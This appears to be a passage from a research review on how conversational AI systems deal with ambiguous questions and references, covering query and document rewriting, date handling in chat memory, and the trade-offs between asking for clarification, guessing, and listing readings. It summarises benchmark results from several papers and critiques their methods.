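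Six models rewrote the questions. When they had the whole conversation, all six produced versions that were, on average, closer in meaning to the reference questions than the users' wording was. The improvement was smaller in longer conversations. With other methods, weak models made the questions worse. PLLuM 12B, a small Polish model, moved them further from the intended meaning both when it had to summarize the conversation first and when it saw only the user's messages.

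To test the search itself, the researchers compared searches using Llama 3.3 70B's rewrites with searches using the reference versions. Four models, including Llama, answered from the top five documents, and the researchers counted how many of those documents each answer cited. The answering models always received the reference question, so any difference had to come from the search. The models cited an average of 1.48 documents after a search with Llama's rewrite and 1.57 after a search with the reference version. Llama's rewrites were nearly as useful as the reference ones. The researchers didn't run this test with the original questions, so it can't show how much rewriting helped.

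In these searches, another model re-ranked the first 100 results. Without re-ranking, the averages were only 0.84 and 0.85, so re-ranking made far more difference than who had rewritten the question. A search that used an invented university document instead of a question reached 1.36 without re-ranking. Even a clear question may be a poor match for the way official documents are written.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested conversations in which the user reveals a request piece by piece. Finding more of the relevant passages didn't consistently improve the answers, because the model still had to combine evidence that had arrived at different points in the conversation.

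### Rewriting the documents

Jang, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment on documents in *From Ambiguity to Accuracy*. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite passages from four collections: BELEBELE (multiple-choice reading questions), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia with short answers), BoolQ (yes/no questions) and NanoSCIDOCS (searches for scientific papers). They prompted the model to replace all ambiguous pronouns and references with explicit names, and gave it three examples, including one where "they" became "the committee". The rewriting removed between a third and a half of the pronouns and made the texts 2% to 5% longer.

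Replacing pronouns with names hardly affected the search. Eight embedding models were tested with a score from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant documents near the top. The overall score rose by at most 0.006, and for two models it didn't change. One likely reason is that most passages already name their subject somewhere. The original passages averaged only two to four pronouns each, and most questions in the datasets used make sense on their own.

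Replacing pronouns could matter more for passages that never name their subject, such as one from the middle of a biography. But GPT-4o-mini received one passage at a time, so it had no name to insert in such passages. A system would have to replace the pronouns before splitting the biography into passages, or supply the title with each passage.

In the answering test, each model received both the question and its passage, so the results did not depend on the search. The table shows how many points the models gained when the passage was rewritten.

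| Models (smaller, larger) | BELEBELE, smaller | BELEBELE, larger | SQuAD 2.0, smaller | SQuAD 2.0, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 7B | 7.8 | 4.0 | 25.3 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | 4.3 | 0.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that smaller models tend to gain more, probably because they are worse at working out references themselves. That is plausible, but the smaller model gained more in only three of these six comparisons. On BoolQ it always gained more, but by only 0.03 points, or about one question. Gemma 2 2B also started at 26.3% on BELEBELE, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its result there is little evidence about pronouns.

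The gains on SQuAD 2.0 are suspiciously large, and the smaller gains on BELEBELE are more believable. Rewriting removed about one pronoun per SQuAD passage, yet Qwen2.5 7B gained 40 points. The score counts words shared with the reference answer, so a model can lose marks for a correct but wordy answer. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B did worse than the smaller Llama on the original passages. When Qwen2.5 7B, rather than GPT-4o-mini, rewrote the passages, the gain for Qwen2.5 3B fell from 25.3 points to 0.5. The paper also reports Mistral 7B's score on the same rewritten passages as 44.0 in one table and 74.0 in another.

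The paper's example shows how hard it is to trace an improvement to a particular pronoun. In a passage about general relativity, a straight path in space-time looks curved in space, and "it is called the ballistic trajectory". Asked what looks curved, a very small Llama model answered with a basketball from a later sentence. After the rewriting, it correctly answered "ballistic trajectory". However, the rewriting had replaced the pronouns in the sentences about the basketball and left the "it" in the sentence containing the answer.

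### Dates in stored conversations

Some chatbots store notes from conversations and search them later. In a stored note, "yesterday" is unclear in much the same way as "she". *DyadMem* requires stored notes to use calendar dates and to make pronouns understandable on their own, as in "she (the user's older sister)". The brackets may contain only information that is explicit in the conversation.

Suppose a user writes on 9 June that they saw the dentist yesterday, and asks in August when that was. The system has to count back from 9 June, not from the day of the question. If it replaces "yesterday" with "8 June" when it stores the note, it only has to work out the date once. *Memory-R2* (2026) describes a system that works out the date when answering, using a prompt that tells the model to count from the date attached to the note. If the question itself contains "last week", the model should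 count from the date of the question, as the prompt in *Memory Type Varies* (2026) specifies. *TReMu* (2025) separates the date of an event from the date on which the user mentioned it, so the dentist appointment belongs under 8 June even though the message is from 9 June.

*DyadMem* doesn't test the effect of this conversion alone. In the closest experiment, *ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) changed only how its system handled dates when storing facts from long conversations. In one version, fixed rules added calendar dates before a language model extracted the facts. In another, the model converted the dates itself while extracting, and in a third it received no guidance about dates.

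The fixed rules did best on questions about time. With both GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.5-27B, they beat conversion by the language model by 3.74 points, or 12 more correct answers out of 321. The language model sometimes wrote down the wrong date, which is worse than storing "yesterday" with the date of the message, because the mistake looks like a fact. The experiment is reasonable evidence that converting dates by rule helps, at least for the expressions the rules cover. It is less clear that any conversion is better than none.

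*SimpleMem* (2026) reports that a system's score on questions about time fell from 58.6 to 25.4 when plain chunks of text replaced its method of compressing conversations. The compression converts dates, but it also resolves pronouns and condenses the conversation, so the drop doesn't show how much converting dates helped.

### Wrong names, lost wording and cost

Some wrong replacements are obvious. Li and colleagues discuss a conversation about restaurants in which the user asks for "the phone number and postcode", and an older rewriting program turns this into a request for the phone number and postcode "of north American food". A plausible mistake is more dangerous because it can hide the ambiguity. If a program changes "Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian" to "Emily told Jessica that Emily bored Brian", it removes "she", the only sign that the sentence was ambiguous.

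The prompt used by Jang and colleagues encourages such mistakes, because it tells the model to resolve every ambiguous pronoun, without the option of leaving any unchanged. GPT-4o-mini was also among the weakest models in Ellinger and Groh's test at noticing that a pronoun had two possible referents. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that its interpretations may differ from a person's, but they don't report how many replacements were wrong. A wrong replacement can do more harm in a document than in a question, because it can affect everyone who later searches the collection instead of just one answer.

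Rewriting can also discard useful wording. *MemUse* (2026) found that rewriting hurt searches of stored conversations, and suggests that a user's casual remark resembled the stored messages more closely than a tidy rewritten question did. One remedy is to keep both versions. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a conversational search competition, joined the user's last message to its rewrite, which consistently worked better than using either one alone.

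Another entry, *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), told its rewriting model to return clear questions unchanged and not to invent anything. The model received only the last three questions and answers. In the conversation about the mosque, the sixth question is whether there is anything significant beside "the mosque", but the previous three exchanges don't include the mosque's name. A rewriter with that limit would have to leave the question vague or make up a name.

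Rewriting questions also delays every search. On the machine Li and colleagues used, two chatbot models rewrote about 2.7 sentences per second. Their own small program, which can only insert phrases from the earlier conversation, rewrote at least 450 per second and led to slightly better answers than GPT-4o-mini's rewrites did. Leaving clear questions unchanged protects their wording but doesn't avoid the delay, since the model still has to read each question to decide whether to rewrite it. Documents need rewriting only once, but there are many more of them. Jang and colleagues rewrote only part of two collections because processing everything would have taken too much computing.

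## Asking the user or answering every reading

Rewriting the question doesn't help when someone opens a chat with "When did the museum open?" in a town with four museums, because nothing shows which one they mean. The model can guess, ask which museum the user has in mind, or give all four opening years with names. A guess may be wrong, asking delays the answer, and listing all four gives the user more to read.

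### What each option costs

Suppose there are *k* readings, the likeliest has probability *p*, and the model knows the answer to all of them. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong answer, *Q* the cost of reading and answering a clarifying question, and *R* the cost of reading one extra answer. The expected costs are

guess: (1 − *p*)*W*

ask: *Q*

list: (*k* − 1)*R*.

In an invented example, a clarifying question takes 10 seconds of the user's time and each extra answer takes 4. A wrong answer wastes 300 seconds if the user acts on it, but only 10 if they notice at once and correct the model.

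| Situation | Guess | Ask | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely readings, mistake goes unnoticed | 150 | 10 | 4 |
| Twenty equally likely readings, mistake goes unnoticed | 285 | 10 | 76 |
| Four readings, one 98% likely, mistake goes unnoticed | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Four equally likely readings, user corrects the mistake | 7.5 | 10 | 12 |

Asking takes less of the user's time on average than guessing when (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *Q*, where *p* is the probability that the likeliest reading is correct, *W* is the time lost to a wrong guess, and *Q* is the time it takes to answer a question. If an unnoticed mistake wastes 300 seconds and answering a question takes 10, asking is better whenever *p* is below about 97%. But if correcting a mistake takes no longer than answering a question, guessing is never worse than asking, because the user spends that time only when the guess is wrong.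 Stating the assumption behind a guess helps the user notice a mistake, which can cut the time lost from 300 seconds to 10.

The sums change if the model doesn't know all the answers. A question is worth only the improvement that its answer makes possible, which is the starting point of *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). Suppose the model knows the answer to any given reading with probability κ. Asking raises its chance of being right from *p*κ to κ, so it pays only if

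κ(1 − *p*)*W* > *Q*.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) gives the same kind of rule for training a model, which should ask if the expected gain in accuracy is greater than the penalty for asking. A model that knows little should therefore ask less often than one that knows a lot, unless it can also use the reply to decide not to answer. People may weigh their options in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could do with all the relevant information.

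Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that decides for each request whether to ask a question or act at once. It lists several things the user might want, weights them, and simulates the user's reply to a possible question. It then estimates how much the reply would improve its response, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if that still scores better than acting at once.

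On household tasks with simulated users, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did about 6 points worse than the first assistant. When users could easily correct a response, the first assistant often determined that asking would bring no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt this way, and generally asked less the more they reasoned.

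### Early work on selective asking

In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) had a GPT-3 model classify each question as ambiguous or clear, then ask for clarification only if it was ambiguous. They made ambiguous questions from quiz questions, often by replacing a name with a pronoun, so that a question about where Judi Dench was born became "Where in England was she born?" On an equal mix of ambiguous and clear questions, accuracy rose from 34% to 55%.

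Always asking scored 53.5%, so nearly all of that gain came from asking at all. Choosing when to ask helped mainly by sparing users needless questions. When Kuhn and colleagues took a fifth off the mark for a correct answer that followed a needless question, selective asking scored 54.4% and constant asking 48.3%. They acknowledge that the size of the penalty was arbitrary. The ambiguous questions were also easier to recognise than most, since a "she" with no earlier text has nothing to refer to.

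In *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) added the idea that ambiguity depends on the model's knowledge. "The national championship" could be in tennis or golf, but it isn't ambiguous for a model that has only learned about one of them. To measure this, they had a model add detail to a question from its own knowledge, and checked how much its average uncertainty about the wording fell. If it fell a lot, they treated the question as ambiguous for that model and trained the model to respond with a clarifying question.

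Mistral 7B reached an F1 of 83.5% on ambiguous quiz questions after training on only 1,382 examples chosen in this way, compared with 76.4% after training on all 10,036 examples with AmbigQA's own labels. On questions with a missing date, the scores were lower, at 44.0% and 33.7% respectively.

### Ambiguity in the world and in the model

Tang and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The question's *world ambiguity* is the number of correct answers it has, here two. Its *model ambiguity* is the number of those answers a particular model can give, so it is one for a model that can give only the 2016 answer.

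They derive a simple rule from the number of correct answers a model can supply. The model should abstain if it can supply none, answer if it can supply one, and ask the user if it can supply several.

The rule that a model shouldn't ask when it knows only one answer is debatable. A user who means the 1967 film will get the wrong name from a model that knows only the 2016 one, though naming the film in the answer could help the user notice the mistake. A model may also know that an earlier film exists without knowing who was in it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out readings like this, which a model can recognise but not answer.

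The model can't look up its own model ambiguity, so they estimate it with an algorithm called CircleClar:

1. Ask the model six times to list every plausible answer to the question, and merge answers that mean the same thing.
2. For each answer, have the model write a disambiguated question to which only that answer is correct, without giving the answer away.
3. Have the same model answer each disambiguated question ten times.
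4. Keep the original answer if it is the most common reply and comes up at least six times.

In the example, "Scarlett Johansson" leads to a question about the 2016 film, and a model with accurate information about the film will answer "Scarlett Johansson" again. If the model had listed an actor who was in neither film, it would be unlikely to write a question that reliably led back to that name. With four candidate answers, the procedure takes 6 + 4 + 40 = 50 responses, plus the work of merging and comparing them.

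The table gives average F1 scores for how well several methods recovered the answers that two models from 2026 could supply. AmbigQA-HQ is the hand-corrected set of 100 questions. ICE, an older method, writes disambiguated questions and then answers them.

| Method | GPT-5.4-mini, AmbigQA-HQ | GPT-5.4-mini, AmbigQA | GPT-5.5, AmbigQA-HQ | GPT-5.5, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request for a list | 59.4% | 38.3% | 68.5% | 46.9% |
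| Fifty separate answers | 55.5% | 39.6% | 61.8% | 44.8% |
| ICE | 63.9% | 55.2% | 77.9% | 69.0% |
| CircleClar | 74.1% | 46.6% | 68.9% | 49.3% |

CircleClar had the best score in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, mostly with weaker models. With GPT-5.5, it was hardly better than asking the model once for a list. The repeated answering mainly removes wrong candidates, and GPT-5.5's lists had fewer of those. On AmbigQA-HQ, 60% of the answers in GPT-5.4-mini's single lists were right, compared with 82% of those that CircleClar kept. For GPT-5.5, the share rose only from 79% to 81%.

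The comparison between CircleClar and ICE is slightly unfair to both methods. The researchers tuned ICE's cut-off separately for every model and dataset, but used the same cut-off for CircleClar throughout. But they decided which answers a model "could supply" with much the same test that CircleClar uses, except that the answer had to come up nine times out of ten.

A model that is consistently wrong will pass the test, because it gives the same wrong answer each time. CircleClar also treats all surviving readings alike, so it would ask the user even if one were 98% likely. By the reasoning above, asking can then be worse than guessing.

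CircleClar uses the number of surviving answers to choose between answering, asking and abstaining. In most settings, this worked better than asking the model to choose. Spelling out the rule in the prompt brought little consistent improvement. Tang and colleagues defined the correct choice by their own rule, so the result shows that CircleClar follows that rule fairly well, but not whether users would be happier with its choices.

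### Ten sampled answers

A less demanding way to find out which answers a model treats as plausible is to have it answer the same question several times. In Belief-Augmented Generation, Baan and colleagues draw ten responses from a model and put them in a new prompt to the same model. If the responses mostly agree, the model should answer. If they address different readings ("in the US..." and "in Canada..."), it should ask the user. If they contradict one another about the facts, it should abstain.

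The researchers tried three versions of the prompt on six models. Gemini-2.5-Flash simulated the user and answered clarifying questions according to a reading hidden from the tested model. After the reply, the researchers sampled ten new responses from the tested model, which could still abstain. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one chosen reading of each AmbigQA question.

| Model | Original question | Disambiguated by annotators | Told to answer, ask or abstain, without samples | With ten samples (range over three prompts) |
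|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9 | 36.3 | 41.5 | 41.7–44.7 |
| OLMo2-13B | 45.3 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 54.9–55.6 |
| OLMo3-7B | 24.7 | 25.2 | 29.5 | 39.8–52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 40.8–60.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 58.8–63.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 68.4–69.8 |

The last two columns leave out questions on which the model abstained, so these large gains don't necessarily mean more correct answers. Suppose a model gets 33 of 100 questions right. If it declines to answer 45 that it would have got wrong, its score rises to 33 out of 55, or 60%. Something like this must explain most of Qwen3-8B's improvement, since even the annotators' disambiguated questions raised its accuracy by less than a point. The researchers' own breakdown confirms that abstaining was the main source of improvement for the Qwen models.

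For Gemini, asking, answering and abstaining contributed more evenly. But the instructions alone had raised its score from 59.1% to 67.4%, and the ten samples added at most another 2.4 points.

The spread of the samples was a good sign that a model was likely to answer wrongly, but it was much less useful for showing whether ambiguity was the cause. Qwen3-14B's ordinary responses were right 68.5% of the time on average for questions it chose to answer directly, compared with 12.2% for questions on which it chose to abstain. Depending on the model, 55% to 64% of the questions that prompted a clarifying question were ambiguous by AmbigQA's labels, compared with 52% to 55% of those answered directly. This difference is small, though errors in the labels may hide some of it.

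Models sometimes invented a reading to account for their own mistakes. If a model's sampled answers named several actors for one film role, it might ask which adaptation the user meant, even though there was only one. A reply helps only if the model has the facts. After the user's reply, the spread of Gemini's answers fell by 54% on average, while the spread for the other five models fell by 2% to 20%.

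Without these instructions, the models asked for clarification or abstained on only about 3% of questions, in line with other tests of untrained behaviour. The method needs no training, and the ten samples can run at the same time. However, it depends on each sample specifying the reading it answers, and short answers often leave that out.

### Training a model to list the readings

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to reply with a list of readings, each with its own answer. In one of their examples, a passage describes the history of Silesia, and the user asks when Bohemia ruled there, then "What other state ruled it?" The model's list gives Greater Moravia if the user means the state before Bohemia, the early Polish state if they mean the one after it, and the Holy Roman Empire if they mean the ruler in the 14th century.

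One method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a question has several reference answers, the score is recall, which rewards complete lists. If it has only one, the score is precision, which falls with each extra answer. The training data only needs to include answers, so nobody has to write out the readings or clarifying questions.

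The tests used Qwen3 4B on two very different tasks. Abg-CoQA consists of questions about a passage, and most of its ambiguity comes from pronouns and other references. Ambrosia consists of database requests, such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. "All answers found" is the share of ambiguous questions for which the list included every reference answer.

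| Test and measure | Prompting only | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA, ambiguous: all answers found | 45.5% | 61.0% |
| Abg-CoQA, ambiguous: precision | 42.7% | 53.5% |
| Abg-CoQA, clear: answer found | 77.7% | 90.9% |
| Abg-CoQA, clear: precision | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Ambrosia, ambiguous: all answers found | 3.8% | 74.1% |
| Ambrosia, ambiguous: precision | 30.8% | 77.5% |
| Ambrosia, clear: answer found | 22.0% | 88.7% |
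| Ambrosia, clear: precision | 18.8% | 74.7% |

Training worked very well on the database requests, where a program can run each query and check the result. The model also found all the answers to 49.1% of the ambiguous requests in another database collection it hadn't trained on. A Qwen3 model almost sixty times its size reached 38.2% with prompting alone.

On the passages, the training didn't teach the model to give clear questions a single answer. It found the right answer more often, but nearly 60% of the answers it listed for clear questions didn't match the reference answer, about the same as before. One likely reason is that Saparina and Lapata showed the model three ambiguous examples for every clear one. The small model trained to ask about pronouns, described earlier, had a similar problem after training on very few clear conversations. With ordinary fine-tuning on the reference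 answers, precision on clear questions reached 70.6%, but the model found all the answers to only 20.3% of the ambiguous ones.

Saparina and Lapata argue that listing unnecessary readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one. That is often true of a list with two entries, which takes a few seconds to read. They limit lists to about five readings and suggest that a clarifying question may work better than a longer list, which agrees with the second row of the cost table.

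In a sample of 60 ambiguous examples, people judged that about nine in ten of the model's stated readings fitted the answers next to them. This matters because a user relies on the reading to pick the right answer. When the model failed, it sometimes named one person in the reading and gave a fact about another in the answer, or offered "The question is ambiguous" as a reading, with "Unknown" as the answer.

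The paper compares the lists with an earlier model trained to ask clarifying questions. On Abg-CoQA, the lists scored 83.0% for similarity in meaning to the reference answers, and the earlier model scored 75.1%. This isn't good evidence that listing answers works better than asking, because the difference could easily come from the underlying models. The earlier model was built on Zephyr 7B, from 2023, while Qwen3 is from 2025.

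### What happens after a model asks

Users don't always give a helpful reply to a clarifying question. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 conversations with six kinds of simulated user. When asked for the details of a planned trip, one kind of user gives a city, dates and a budget. Another refuses, saying, "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine." In both cases, the model should then answer. The other four kinds give vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong replies, and the model should ask again.

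The table shows how often four of the models made the right choice after the user's reply. The last column is the average for the four unhelpful kinds of reply.

| Model | User gave the details: answer | User refused: answer | Unhelpful reply: ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 35.6% | 94.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 48.7% | 14.5% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 40.7% | 80.7% |
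| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6% | 72.9% | 44.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B tended to answer too early, as Luo and colleagues conclude about models in general, but Claude and Gemini mostly asked questions when they should have answered. Claude asked a further question in 63% of the conversations where the user had just supplied the details, and Gemini kept asking 85% of the users who had refused to say more. Some of those questions may have been reasonable, because nobody recorded which details each request needed. The models also had to choose between answering and asking, so they got no credit for answering with a stated assumption, which would often be the best response to someone who says anything is fine.

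The paper also reports that accuracy, averaged over the ten models, falls from 77% at the first turn to 54% at the second and 49% at the third. Much of this fall probably occurs because a conversation seems to count as correct at the second turn only if the model chose correctly at both turns. For every model, the second-turn figure is within a percentage point of its first-turn accuracy multiplied by its average accuracy after the user's reply. For Claude, these are 75.1% and 74.8%, which multiply to 56.2%, and the reported figure is 56.3%. Taken separately, the choices after the user's reply are right 71% of the time on average, only slightly less often than those at the first turn.

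The third turn isn't directly comparable either, because it no longer includes the users who gave the details or refused. Gemini's figure rises from 64.4% to 79.7% once the users it handled worst are gone.

Luo and colleagues improved the choices of two small models by splitting the task into steps. One step tracks which details are missing or contradictory, and another identifies the kind of user. Accuracy after the user's reply rose from 57.9% to 88.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71.2% to 88.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The system chooses from the same six kinds of user that the researchers had simulated, an advantage it wouldn't have with real people. Even so, Llama asked needlessly in 42% of the conversations with users who had given the details.

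### Search agents that can ask

When an agent searches in several steps, an early mistake can spoil all the later steps. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 search tasks, mostly in Chinese, with one to three unclear points each. Of the 463 unclear points, 125 are false statements in the question rather than ambiguities. The others leave open which person or thing, which version, or which standard of comparison the user means. At each step, the agent can search, ask a simulated user or answer.

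When eleven models from 2026 were given no hint that the tasks might be ambiguous, the best, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, completed 43.1% of them. It asked 0.84 questions per task, although the average task has 2.2 unclear points. With unambiguous versions of the questions, it completed 71.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate rose from 40.8% to 81.0%.

Tao and colleagues then looked at how the agents had handled individual ambiguous steps. Averaged over nine models, agents that searched and then asked the user got the step right 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed without much searching and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. Repeated searching often turns up several candidates, so the last group may have had good reason to suspect an ambiguity, but they didn't ask about it.

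These figures overstate what asking would achieve in practice. The agents chose when to ask, so the steps where they guessed may have been harder. The researchers also designed every ambiguity so that one clue from the user would resolve it, and the simulated user had that clue. A real user who has forgotten which version of a report they read can't supply it.

Telling the agents to watch for ambiguity made them ask more questions, but it improved their detection of unclear points more than their final answers. Across the ten models with results both with and without this hint, the F1 for detection rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, while the share of completed tasks rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. With the hint, Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions and got more of the individual steps right, but completed slightly fewer tasks (38.9%, down from 39.8%). How often a model asks is also a poor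 guide to how well it asks. Without the hint, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but about 95% of them were about the right thing.
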